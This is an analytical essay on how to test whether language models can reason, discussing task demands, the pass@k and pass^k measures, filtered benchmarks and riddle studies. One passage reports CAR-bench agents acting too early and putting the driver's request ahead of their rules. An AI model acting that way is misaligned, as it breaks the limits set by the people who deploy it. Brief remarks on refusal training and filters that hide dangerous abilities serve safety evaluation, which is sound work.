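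The clearest experiment on task demands compares two ways of testing a model's grammar. A tester can ask the model which of two sentences is better English, or can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Asking tests both whether the model's probabilities follow the grammatical rule and whether the model can report on them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They used 735 sentence pairs to test grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and 395 to test plausibility, such as a pair in which an archer releases either an arrow or an interview.

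Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the better score. The exceptions included the larger GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well on some plausibility questions. Models that scored above chance did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged each alone. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar can't prove that the model lacks the rule.

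That conclusion is sound for these models, but it only partly applies to reasoning. A grammatical rule can be directly reflected in which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. The answer to a reasoning problem usually takes several steps, and a model might assign the right answer a higher probability just because its words often occur together. Hu and Levy also gave no worked examples in their prompts, and they acknowledge that examples might have improved the answers to direct questions. Millière and Rathkopf also treat the need to count in a shuffled alphabet as a task demand.

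In a 2023 paper that Hu and Levy discuss, the linguist Roni Katzir argues that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models, because a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People who misread a sentence can recover if they get more time, but in his view extra time and resources do not help a model. Waiting longer does not change a single prediction, since a model given the same text calculates the same probabilities for the next word. But Katzir's claim is wrong for a model that writes out intermediate steps, because each step changes the text the next prediction is based on.

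These intermediate steps matter for the second kind of factor, the limit on computation. Millière and Rathkopf compare a direct answer to mental arithmetic and a chain of thought to working with pen and paper. They cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems in one pass, but that each word they write extends what they can compute. One objection to such comparisons is that written steps may add information as well as time. An experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues avoids this objection because it can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything.

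Millière and Rathkopf gave this model a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the ___ "were too big". The model favored the wrong word, "jars", with few internal rounds, but favored "glow sticks" with more. The sentence never changed, so no hint in the prompt can explain the improvement. A single sentence with two possible answers is only an illustration, but Geiping and colleagues also found that more rounds raised the model's scores on sets of reasoning problems.

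The evidence for interference comes from a very small network that Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed new ones. With more training it developed a general method, but it kept failing new sums because the memorized answers still affected its output. Its score on new sums jumped only after further training had removed those answers. The researchers isolated the general method's contribution and could see it forming before the scores improved.

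An opponent can say that an ability is just fragile if another process overrides it so easily. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the competent mechanism exists inside the network, and that researchers can isolate it and check that it works. This answer is convincing for the small network but unproven for large models, whose reasoning failures researchers have rarely analyzed in this way. When o1 copied the old argument about the chameleons, a memorized solution may have overridden a working method, but nobody has located such a method inside o1.

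An experiment with coded messages leaves the same question open. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 may have had a sound decoding method that its bias toward likely sentences overrode, or it may have had only part of a method and guessed the rest. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

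### GPT-4 and the rude remark

Researchers can test rival explanations even when they can't look inside a model. Strachan and colleagues did this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), which compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with about 1,900 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of the tests, but it did badly on stories about a faux pas. In one, Jill has just moved house and bought new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. GPT-4 correctly answered that Lisa should not have said this. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't include this information, which the test marks as wrong because it accepts only "no".

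Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's failure. It might have failed to infer anything about what Lisa knew. It might have identified both possibilities without being able to choose between them. Or it might have worked out which was more likely but did not give an answer that the story never states. To test these explanations, they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which is hard to explain if it couldn't draw the inference or couldn't rank the possibilities.

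A model that always assumes ignorance would also have got a perfect score, so the researchers wrote new versions of the stories. In some the speaker probably did know, and in others the story left it open. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, in much the same pattern as people's, which suggests that its earlier failure was not an inability to work out what the speaker knew. Llama 2 had beaten the human participants on the original test, but its answers did not change in this way. It tended to say that the speaker didn't know even when the story suggested otherwise, so its original score was not good evidence that it could reason about the speaker's knowledge.

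This is the best single case for the view, because the researchers identified the obstacle, removed it, and checked that removing it didn't simply give away the answer. GPT-4 still made a social mistake. Most people understand that the original question asks for a sensible guess, and a model that will say only what it is certain of has misjudged what the questioner wants. But that is different from failing to work out what Lisa knew. The result applies to the GPT-4 of 2023, and later models may be more or less cautious.

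### Supplying the earlier steps

In a problem with several steps, an early mistake can make a model fail a later step that it would otherwise have got right. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general method called causal task decomposition. They tested 12 models that accept images and video as well as text, including GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K2.5. They set thinking to high where they could choose, and otherwise left it at its default.

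They divided 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depended on which. Then they asked each question under three conditions: with no help, with the correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, and with wrong answers to those steps. If $N$ is the accuracy without help and $I$ the accuracy with correct earlier answers, the share of errors that the help removes is

$$\frac{I-N}{1-N}$$

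A large share suggests that the trouble began upstream. A small share suggests that it lies in the step itself.

| Type of step | Accuracy without help | With correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

In the first column, the models scored lowest on the cognitive steps, which involve the most reasoning. When the models were given correct answers to earlier steps, the cognitive steps moved from last place to second. Most of the errors on spatial and temporal steps remained, so the more persistent weaknesses seem to be there. In one task, supplying the correct answer to a single earlier step raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%. The most useful step to supply was rarely the one on which the models scored worst, so a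 researcher can't find the source of a failure just by looking for the lowest score.

However, 10 of the 12 models also improved on the cognitive steps when the earlier answers were wrong, apparently because seeing the problem laid out in steps helped regardless of what the steps contained. This can account for only part of the gain, because wrong answers never raised a model's accuracy by more than 12 points, while correct ones raised it by 31 on average. The comparison is also imperfect because correct answers sometimes came with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while wrong answers came only as text. The 54% figure therefore supports the claim that many failures start in earlier steps, but it isn't an exact measure of how many do.

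Hu and colleagues call accuracy when the earlier answers are correct "intrinsic" capability. The term is slightly too strong because the method removes only the obstacles that someone thought to list. Any remaining error may come from a real gap in the ability or from an obstacle that nobody listed.

The same idea applies to purely verbal problems. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. Models reverse such facts without difficulty when the prompt contains them, so the weak point is how training stores facts, not the inference from "A is B" to "B is A".

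### Whether an excuse can always be found

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented extensively with GPT-3, holds the boldest version of this view. In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020) he wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A bad prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings can make a model fail at something it can do. Gwern therefore judges a model's ability by whether at least one prompt works.

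Gwern's sentence has a sound point of logic behind it, but both halves are too strong. One example is enough to prove that some prompt gets the right answer, while proving that no prompt does would require testing every possible prompt. But a right answer can be a lucky guess, which proves nothing about knowledge, or the prompt can give the answer away. A system that guesses between two options has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Three correct answers in ten to an open question, where thousands of wrong answers are possible, would be much better evidence.

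Repeated failure with a single prompt can be evidence of more than poor performance. If a model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. So 300 straight failures are good evidence that the model almost never succeeds with that prompt, though a different prompt might work better.

Gwern's standard leads to the main objection to this view, which is that no test result could count against it. When a model fails, its defender can blame the wording, then the format once the wording is fixed, and then the amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf invite this objection when they warn testers not to overlook the "persistent possibility" of an auxiliary cause, since a possibility that always persists can excuse any failure. Even failure on every attempt can be excused. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) points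 out that someone with an accurate map of Toronto who reads the compass backwards will get lost consistently. Cohen's critics faced a similar defence of human reasoners, in which no error could ever count as incompetence.

The reply is that a possible excuse counts for little until someone tests it. Researchers who blame an auxiliary factor have to draw a prediction from it that could turn out false, and ideally they should measure the factor separately from the failure it is meant to explain. If the problem is a backwards compass, for example, the traveller should find the way once somebody turns the map round. The claim that GPT-4 was too cautious about Lisa passed such a test. It would have failed if GPT-4 had picked at random when allowed to say what was more likely.

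Models' well-known trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" also has an explanation of this kind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. They regard the failure as closer to a problem of eyesight than of thinking. Anyone can check how the software splits a word without looking at the model's answers.

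Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a failure supports the conclusion that an ability is absent only if there is no equally good explanation in which the ability is present. This rule discourages hasty verdicts against models but still allows sceptical conclusions. In their example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. Each failure could be excused separately, but the student more likely cheated or had memorized the tutor's questions.

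Probability theory shows how the balance can shift. After a failure, the odds that an ability is present change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{fail})}=\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{absent})}$$

Suppose that someone starts out undecided, with odds of one to one. The test has a confusing format that would make even a capable model fail 60% of the time, while a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. One failure then lowers the probability that the ability is present only from 50% to about 39%. Now the tester fixes the format, so that a capable model would fail just 10% of the time, and the model fails again. The probability drops to about 6%. The defender can still suggest another obstacle, but it has to be one that was likely all along, and each fair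 test that the model fails leaves fewer of those. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two failures don't share some hidden cause.)

The 2025 PHANTOM RECALL experiment is a rough real-world example. The added instructions helped only a little, which counts against blaming the failures on memorized solutions. But the instructions were so mild that memorized solutions could still be the cause.

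This reply doesn't settle which obstacles count as auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This criterion is easy to apply to grammar, since children follow rules of agreement long before they can discuss them. It's much harder to apply to theory of mind, as the dispute over the transparent bag showed.

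Ability and performance are even harder to separate in reasoning, because part of reasoning well is noticing which facts matter. A hint about the purpose of the trip to the car wash may therefore supply part of the reasoning being tested. No experiment can decide whether it does until people agree on what the ability to reason includes.

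## The view that an ability is reliable success under stated conditions

On the third view, "Can it reason?" has no answer until someone specifies the conditions and how often the model has to succeed. For example, GPT-5.2 seems unable to answer the car-wash question at default settings but able to with thinking enabled. People who hold this view don't think there is a further fact about whether it "really" can.

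The conditions include seemingly minor details, such as whether a model has been trained to stop after answering. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe a model whose score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 46.82% during further training at the Chinese company Baidu. The model often wrote the correct answer and then kept going, because a bug had removed the part of the training that teaches a model to stop. This made it look as if the model had become worse at reasoning. Fixing the bug raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44 with the same training data. Li and colleagues define capability as a stable pattern of behaviour under specified conditions, which summarises the third view.

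### One lucky throw

In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny used darts to explain why a single success isn't enough to show an ability. A hopeless player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime, but he couldn't do it again if asked.

Yet it sounds odd to tell a darts player who has just hit the bull's-eye that he wasn't able to. *Abilities and Success* discusses this intuition and the opposing one. Before the fact, "I can surf that wave" is a claim that surfing it is within my control, and a fluke wouldn't show that. Once I have surfed it, it seems natural to infer that I was able to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a distinction that accommodates both intuitions. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in a simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result, and philosophers disagree about how much.

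The encyclopedia also distinguishes abilities by the range of circumstances in which someone can use them. A tennis player who can serve only when there is little wind and nothing to distract her has an ability, but a narrow one. Similarly, in Jo's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually got the car-wash question right only if the prompt made it write down the situation first.

### What it means for a model to try

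The best-known philosophical account of ability is the conditional analysis, according to which someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this account to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

Under their full definition, the tester first decides which questions belong to the task and what counts as success. The model is only the trained network. Background conditions are the other things that can vary, such as the wording of the prompt, the way the software samples words, and any filters a company has placed around the model. The model has the capability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the questions: if the best explanation of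 the model's output is that it was directed at the task, the output succeeds.

They use "trying" to mean being directed at the task, and they don't claim that a model has intentions. They propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when a relevant part of the question changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes.

A model that answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34 may be right only by coincidence. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the + sign with "plus" should not. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would still answer 57 after the change to 24, which would show that it wasn't adding. If the prompt had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the answer might change when only the + sign did, and that would also show that the model wasn't adding.

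Harding and Sharadin use "reliably" to mean success across a range of suitable questions, with a threshold that depends on the capability. For writing hate speech, for example, a single situation in which the model does it may be enough to worry about.

### What follows for failed tests

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure. The tester writes many questions, runs them under several sets of conditions, and uses a test chosen in advance to discard every output that doesn't count as an attempt. The model has the ability if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

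On this view, a failure counts against a model only if the model was trying, and even then only against its ability under the conditions of the test. The distinction between trying and succeeding explains why two common aids work differently. Worked examples in the prompt help a model attempt the right task, according to Harding and Sharadin, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries to fulfill them, and leaves the ability in place.

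This definition makes it hard to show that a system lacks an ability. A tester can't try every set of conditions, so the claim that none works always goes beyond the evidence. Gwern's standard of finding at least one prompt that works has the same problem. But this definition is stricter about what counts as success, because a prompt that gives away the answer won't pass the test for trying.

Discarding non-attempts creates a bigger problem for reasoning tests. A model might say "walk" whether the person wants to wash a car or buy a coffee at the car wash. Its answer doesn't respond to the purpose of the trip, so by the behavioural test it wasn't trying to solve the problem, and the tester discards the failure. But ignoring the purpose is what a sceptic means by failing to reason. The same goes for o1 when it repeated the old chameleon argument after the numbers had changed. If a tester discards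 all such cases, a model could get a high score for reasoning because its worst reasoning didn't count. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they don't say how narrow is too narrow. A tester should at least report how many answers they discarded.

They acknowledge other gaps in the idea of trying. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, so the second half of the test can't be applied. It can also be unclear how much a question must be reworded before it no longer tests memory. And no test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as real understanding and a very good sense of which words go together. To tell them apart, researchers may have to look inside the model.

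The hardest case is a model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that statement is definitely true or false, because their notion of trying is so thin. One repair they mention is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a text model, this means having a reasonable probability of producing the relevant text. The requirement helps with hate speech, but it brings a success rate back into the definition, and someone still has to decide what probability is reasonable.

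### At least one success, or eight in a row

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the probability that all of them succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The first formula subtracts from one the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the two measures give very different results for the same model.

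| Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.000001% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 92% |

A model that is right 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need to be right about 98.7% of the time. The values in the middle column are nearly the same for a model that is right half the time and one that almost never fails, and the values in the last column are nearly the same for the two weakest models.

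Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools, on simulated customer service in *τ-bench*. They proposed measuring reliability by pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

A newer test, *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), evaluates models as in-car assistants. It gives them 58 tools for functions such as navigation and climate control, along with 19 rules, and another language model plays the driver. Of the 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary, 90 lack something the agent needs and require it to admit this, and 50 involve an ambiguous request. For instance, a driver might ask for a new route to Paris when there are several, and the agent has to check for a stored preference before asking which one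 the driver wants.

GPT-5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 68% of the ambiguous tasks, but all three times on only 36%. No model in the January 2026 results scored above 50% on the stricter measure for these tasks, and the best average across all three task types was 54%. Kirmayr and colleagues found that models tended to act too early, putting the driver's request ahead of the rules.

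GPT-5's two percentages also show that its failures weren't all of one kind. Out of 50 ambiguous tasks, it succeeded every time on 18, some of the time on 16, and never on 16. If it had been equally unreliable on all of them, a 36% rate of three straight successes would mean a 71% chance on each attempt, and it would have succeeded at least once on about 98% of the tasks. So unreliability explains only part of the result. On nearly a third of the tasks it was failing consistently, at least over three attempts. (Some of the variation may also come from the simulated driver, who doesn't necessarily phrase things the same way each time.)

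*TRACE* (2026), which uses the same test, calls pass@k a model's "potential" and pass^k its "consistency". These terms are sensible because calling either measure the model's "ability" without further comment would settle the dispute by definition.

The required success rate also matters when tasks differ in length. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since revised its set of tasks, and the 50% figure was very uncertain. Even so, the same results support saying that the model can do tasks that take almost five hours and that it can't be counted on for tasks of more than half an hour. These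 rates are averages over different tasks, so a 50% rate could mean that the model always solves half of the tasks of that length and never solves the rest.

### Right in every wording

Some researchers want a stricter standard than a high average. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed that testers should define a competence by a rule, and then check whether a model applies the rule correctly to every problem it covers. A program generates the problems and can make them larger without changing the rule. It also writes each problem in several equivalent ways. If $C_k$ is 1 when the model answers version $k$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the condition for each problem is

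$$C_0 = C_1 = \dots = C_K = 1$$

The model has to meet this condition for the whole family of problems.

The main family of questions is about people standing in a line. The prompt gives the order of each pair of neighbours in shuffled sentences, such as "Joseph is in front of James", and always asks whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version reverses some of the sentences ("James is behind Joseph") and reshuffles them all. The lines had from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of questions at each length, and guessing would score 50%.

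With 4 people, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, it answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but both versions only 56.8% of the time. Chance explains some of the inconsistency, but the wording also seems to matter. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to an identical question asked twice 96.4% of the time, but gave the same answer to the two versions only 87.9% of the time. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right", with the same orderings, cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%. The same change raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking turned off, from 81.4% to 86.2%.

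Reasoning before answering made a large difference to GPT-5.4, a newer model.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect with up to 1,024 people but did badly on the reworded questions with 2,048. The program used a different method to choose which sentences to reverse at that length, so the extra people may not be the only cause.

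Jiang and Zhai count such failures as violations of the competence condition, even though the models do well over a wide range, because a claim to competence covers the whole family. The rule for putting people in order is the same for 4 people and for 2,000, and it's so elementary that lacking it is hardly an excuse for failure. A finite test can therefore refute the claim but never prove it. They don't extend this to reasoning in general, and they warn against concluding from these failures that a model lacks all useful reasoning abilities.

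The warning is needed because the test has a shortcut. A person at the end of the line appears in only one sentence. If the question is about Heather and Michelle, who are at the two ends, "Heather is in front of Charles" is enough to show that Heather is in front of everyone. A model can fail with 1,024 people because it didn't find or correctly read one sentence among 1,023, so failing is poor evidence that it can't follow a chain of inferences. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this.

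Taken literally, the condition also rules out any system that ever makes a mistake. It amounts to pass^k with no limit on $k$. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of answering 1,000 questions without an error, and so would a person with the same error rate. The proposal is more useful for finding where a model stops being dependable than as a definition of competence. Harding and Sharadin's definition is too lenient if a tester uses it carelessly, since it requires only one set of conditions in which the model does well. Both definitions belong to the third view, so people who agree that ability depends on conditions can still disagree about whether a model has to succeed in one set of conditions or in all of them.

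### Which standard to use

The answer depends on what somebody wants to know. A driver who talks to an assistant in a car needs it to work the first time, at its standard settings, and to keep working, because she won't try eight prompts and keep the best result. The relevant measures for her are default behaviour and something like pass^k.

By contrast, a safety tester who has to rule out a danger must look for the best performance anyone could get from the model with good prompts, tools and many attempts. A model that produces working instructions for an attack only once in a hundred tries is still dangerous, because someone can keep asking. Harding and Sharadin add that a perfect filter could stop a model from ever showing a dangerous ability in a product while leaving the ability intact, so the model would still be dangerous without the filter.

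Repeated attempts are only useful to someone who can recognize a success. A mathematician whose software checks proofs can let a model fail 99 times and keep the one proof that works. A person who doesn't know whether to drive to the car wash gains nothing from seven answers of "drive" and three of "walk", except perhaps by taking a vote. For this reason pass@k can overstate how useful a model is even when it correctly measures what the model can produce. (The same measure is at the centre of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, gives them new abilities.)

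People draw wrong conclusions when they use a test result for the wrong purpose. A model that fails ten times at default settings could still be harmful, and customers can't assume they can depend on a model because of one impressive success after long prompting.

### What success rates leave out

Testers would still have a use for the word "reason" even if they always stated the conditions and the success rates, because a success rate doesn't show how a model gets its answers. How it gets them matters as soon as the questions change.

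An earlier version of Jiang and Zhai's program accidentally listed the people's names in the same order as the line, so anyone could read the answer off the list. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on such problems, and it got at least 99% right at every length up to 2,048 people. When they shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the original wording and 66.1% on the reworded questions, only a few points better than before the training. The model had succeeded reliably under the first conditions, but mostly because it had learned to read the answer off the list.

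Harding and Sharadin give similar cases, which is why they don't define ability by success alone. The early language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely because it treated a conclusion as valid when it shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a man who has memorized which vases in a collection are forgeries. An auctioneer who sells only vases from that collection can safely employ him, but shouldn't rely on him for a vase he hasn't seen.

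When we say that someone worked out an answer by reasoning, we are partly predicting how they will do on the next problem, including one that no tester thought of. We can express that prediction as success rates, but only if we test many more kinds of question and remove the likely shortcuts. Defenders of the third view can say that the word "reason" never usefully meant more than this. People who think reasoning is a particular kind of process will disagree, because a large enough collection of shortcuts could in principle pass all of those tests too. The disagreement hardly matters for a narrow job. For example, the retrained Qwen model would work for a user whose lists of names always arrive in the right order.

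## What zero-shot tests without filtering show about default behaviour

Most people who use a chatbot ask a plain question and read the first answer, and a zero-shot test at default settings copies that situation. Such a test is unfiltered if the tester counts every question, answer, model and human participant. Opper's test of 53 models on the car-wash question came close to this.

The score from such a test estimates how often one model in one configuration correctly answers plain questions of a certain kind. It doesn't show what the same model could do with a few worked examples, with reasoning mode on, or with several attempts.

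How well the estimate carries over to other questions of the same kind depends mostly on how many different questions the tester asked. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 80 easy ones right but only a 30% chance on each of the other 20. Its expected score is 82%. If the tester asks $n$ questions $k$ times each, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the true average for questions of that kind) is

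$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{w}{k}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the chance of success varies from question to question, and $w$, the average of $p(1-p)$, measures how much the result varies when the same question is repeated. In this example $\sigma^2$ is about 0.068 and $w$ is 0.08. Asking the 100 questions once gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Asking each of them ten times reduces it only to 2.7 points, while asking 1,000 different questions once, which takes the same number of answers, reduces it to 1.2.

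Opper asked a single question, so repeating it could not show how the models do on others. That question also became famous because chatbots got it wrong. People rarely share questions that chatbots answer correctly, so a famous failure is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, even if the test itself filters nothing out.

### Four kinds of filter

A tester can filter questions, answers, models or human participants, and each filter can push the result up or down.

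| Filter | Common example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Keeping only those a model failed | Lowers that model's score and makes other models look better beside it |
| Questions | Dropping those that no model solves | Raises every score |
| Answers | Leaving out replies that were cut off | Raises the score if long replies come mostly from hard questions |
| Answers | Keeping the best of several attempts | Raises the score |
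| Models | Testing only cheap or old ones | Understates what the best models do |
| Models | Reporting only the best performer | Overstates what a typical model does |
| Human participants | Leaving out people who already know a puzzle | Lowers the human score on that puzzle |
| Human participants | Leaving out people who seem inattentive | Raises the human score |

The 100-question test shows how much filtering questions can change a score. Suppose the tester runs the model once and keeps only the questions it failed, to build a harder test. The model should fail about 4 of the 80 easy questions and 14 of the 20 hard ones, so the new test has 18 questions. On a fresh run, it should get 3.8 of the 4 easy questions and 4.2 of the 14 hard ones right, for a score of 8 out of 18, or about 44%.

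The same model therefore scores 82% on the full test and 44% on the filtered one. It scored 0% on those 18 questions in the original run because the tester selected the ones it got wrong. Someone who repeated the 18 questions a month later could easily report that the model had improved from 0% to 44%, although nothing about it had changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the original failures were bad luck, so the model will usually get some of those questions right on a second run.

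The filter also distorts comparisons. A second model with the same chance of success as the first on each question would score 44% on the new test, where the first model had scored zero. Keeping only the questions that the first model got right would instead raise its expected score on a fresh run to 90%.

Filtering can still help a researcher find a model's weaknesses. Of the 18 questions that remain after filtering, 14 are hard for the model, compared with 20 out of 100 in the full test. But it is a mistake to report the filtered score as if it described the model's usual behaviour.

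### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) compared models with people on riddles whose trick the researchers had removed. One of the original riddles is about a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which the one-night stay fully explains. The researchers wrote 30 such pairs. The altered riddles resemble the trivialized puzzles of Malek and colleagues, but here people also answered both versions.

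The researchers asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times. The 100 human participants came from a pool at Princeton University and answered six questions each, on paper, in a quiet room with no time limit. The researchers also measured how well the models had memorized the original riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word.

| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recalled almost word for word |
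|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
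| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, while people did much better on them. Harsh marking can't explain the models' low scores, because the researchers accepted any answer that worked. A model could say that the horse was named Sunday even in the altered version and still get credit. (Their original plan accepted only one answer per riddle. Marking by that plan gives the same overall pattern.)

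Memory explains part of the drop. For each standard deviation increase in how well a model recalled a riddle, its odds of solving the original rose by 43% and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. This is good evidence that the famous answer interfered with solving the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones, so recalling a riddle doesn't force a model to give the famous answer.

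Several of the test settings limit what can be concluded from these scores. All the models got the same prompt, which asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. A model that follows this instruction literally answers first, so its explanation can't work as a chain of thought. The researchers tried no other wording, such as a warning that some of the questions contain no trick, so it's unclear how much the prompt affected the scores.

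Fascendini and colleagues also report that no model used a thinking mode. This is doubtful for the two Gemini models, whose settings they left at the defaults. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 models think by default. According to its Japanese help page *Gemini が考えています*, users can't switch thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of the model in the riddle study. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) sent Gemini 3.1 Pro a one-sentence question without asking for reasoning, and the model used 188 reasoning tokens. Akimitsu also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning by default.

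So the model that did best on the altered riddles had probably reasoned before it answered. Reasoning can't fully explain its score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reasoned too and got only 47%. The overall pattern doesn't depend on either model, since the other seven average 82% on the genuine riddles and 46% on the altered ones. The researchers turned off Qwen3.5's thinking because its replies kept timing out, so its scores don't describe its default behaviour.

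The researchers dropped 8 of the 600 human trials because the participant already knew the riddle, but they kept every riddle that a model had memorized. In principle this favours the models on the genuine riddles, but the effect is small. Even if all 8 dropped trials had been correct answers to genuine riddles, restoring them would raise the human score by less than two points.

A bigger difficulty is that the study excluded people who knew the original riddles well, so a remembered answer could mislead the models but mostly not the people. Someone who has never heard the cowboy riddle has no famous answer to give by mistake. The human scores show that the altered questions are easy for someone who comes to them fresh, but not that people resist a familiar answer better than models do. Testing that would require participants who know the originals well.

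The researchers also removed 87 of the models' 5,400 answers because they were missing or ambiguous. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge and told it to count a reply as ambiguous if it corrected itself midway. This was an unfortunate choice, since noticing midway that the trick is missing is a sign of the flexibility they were looking for. But 87 answers are too few to move either average by more than about three points.

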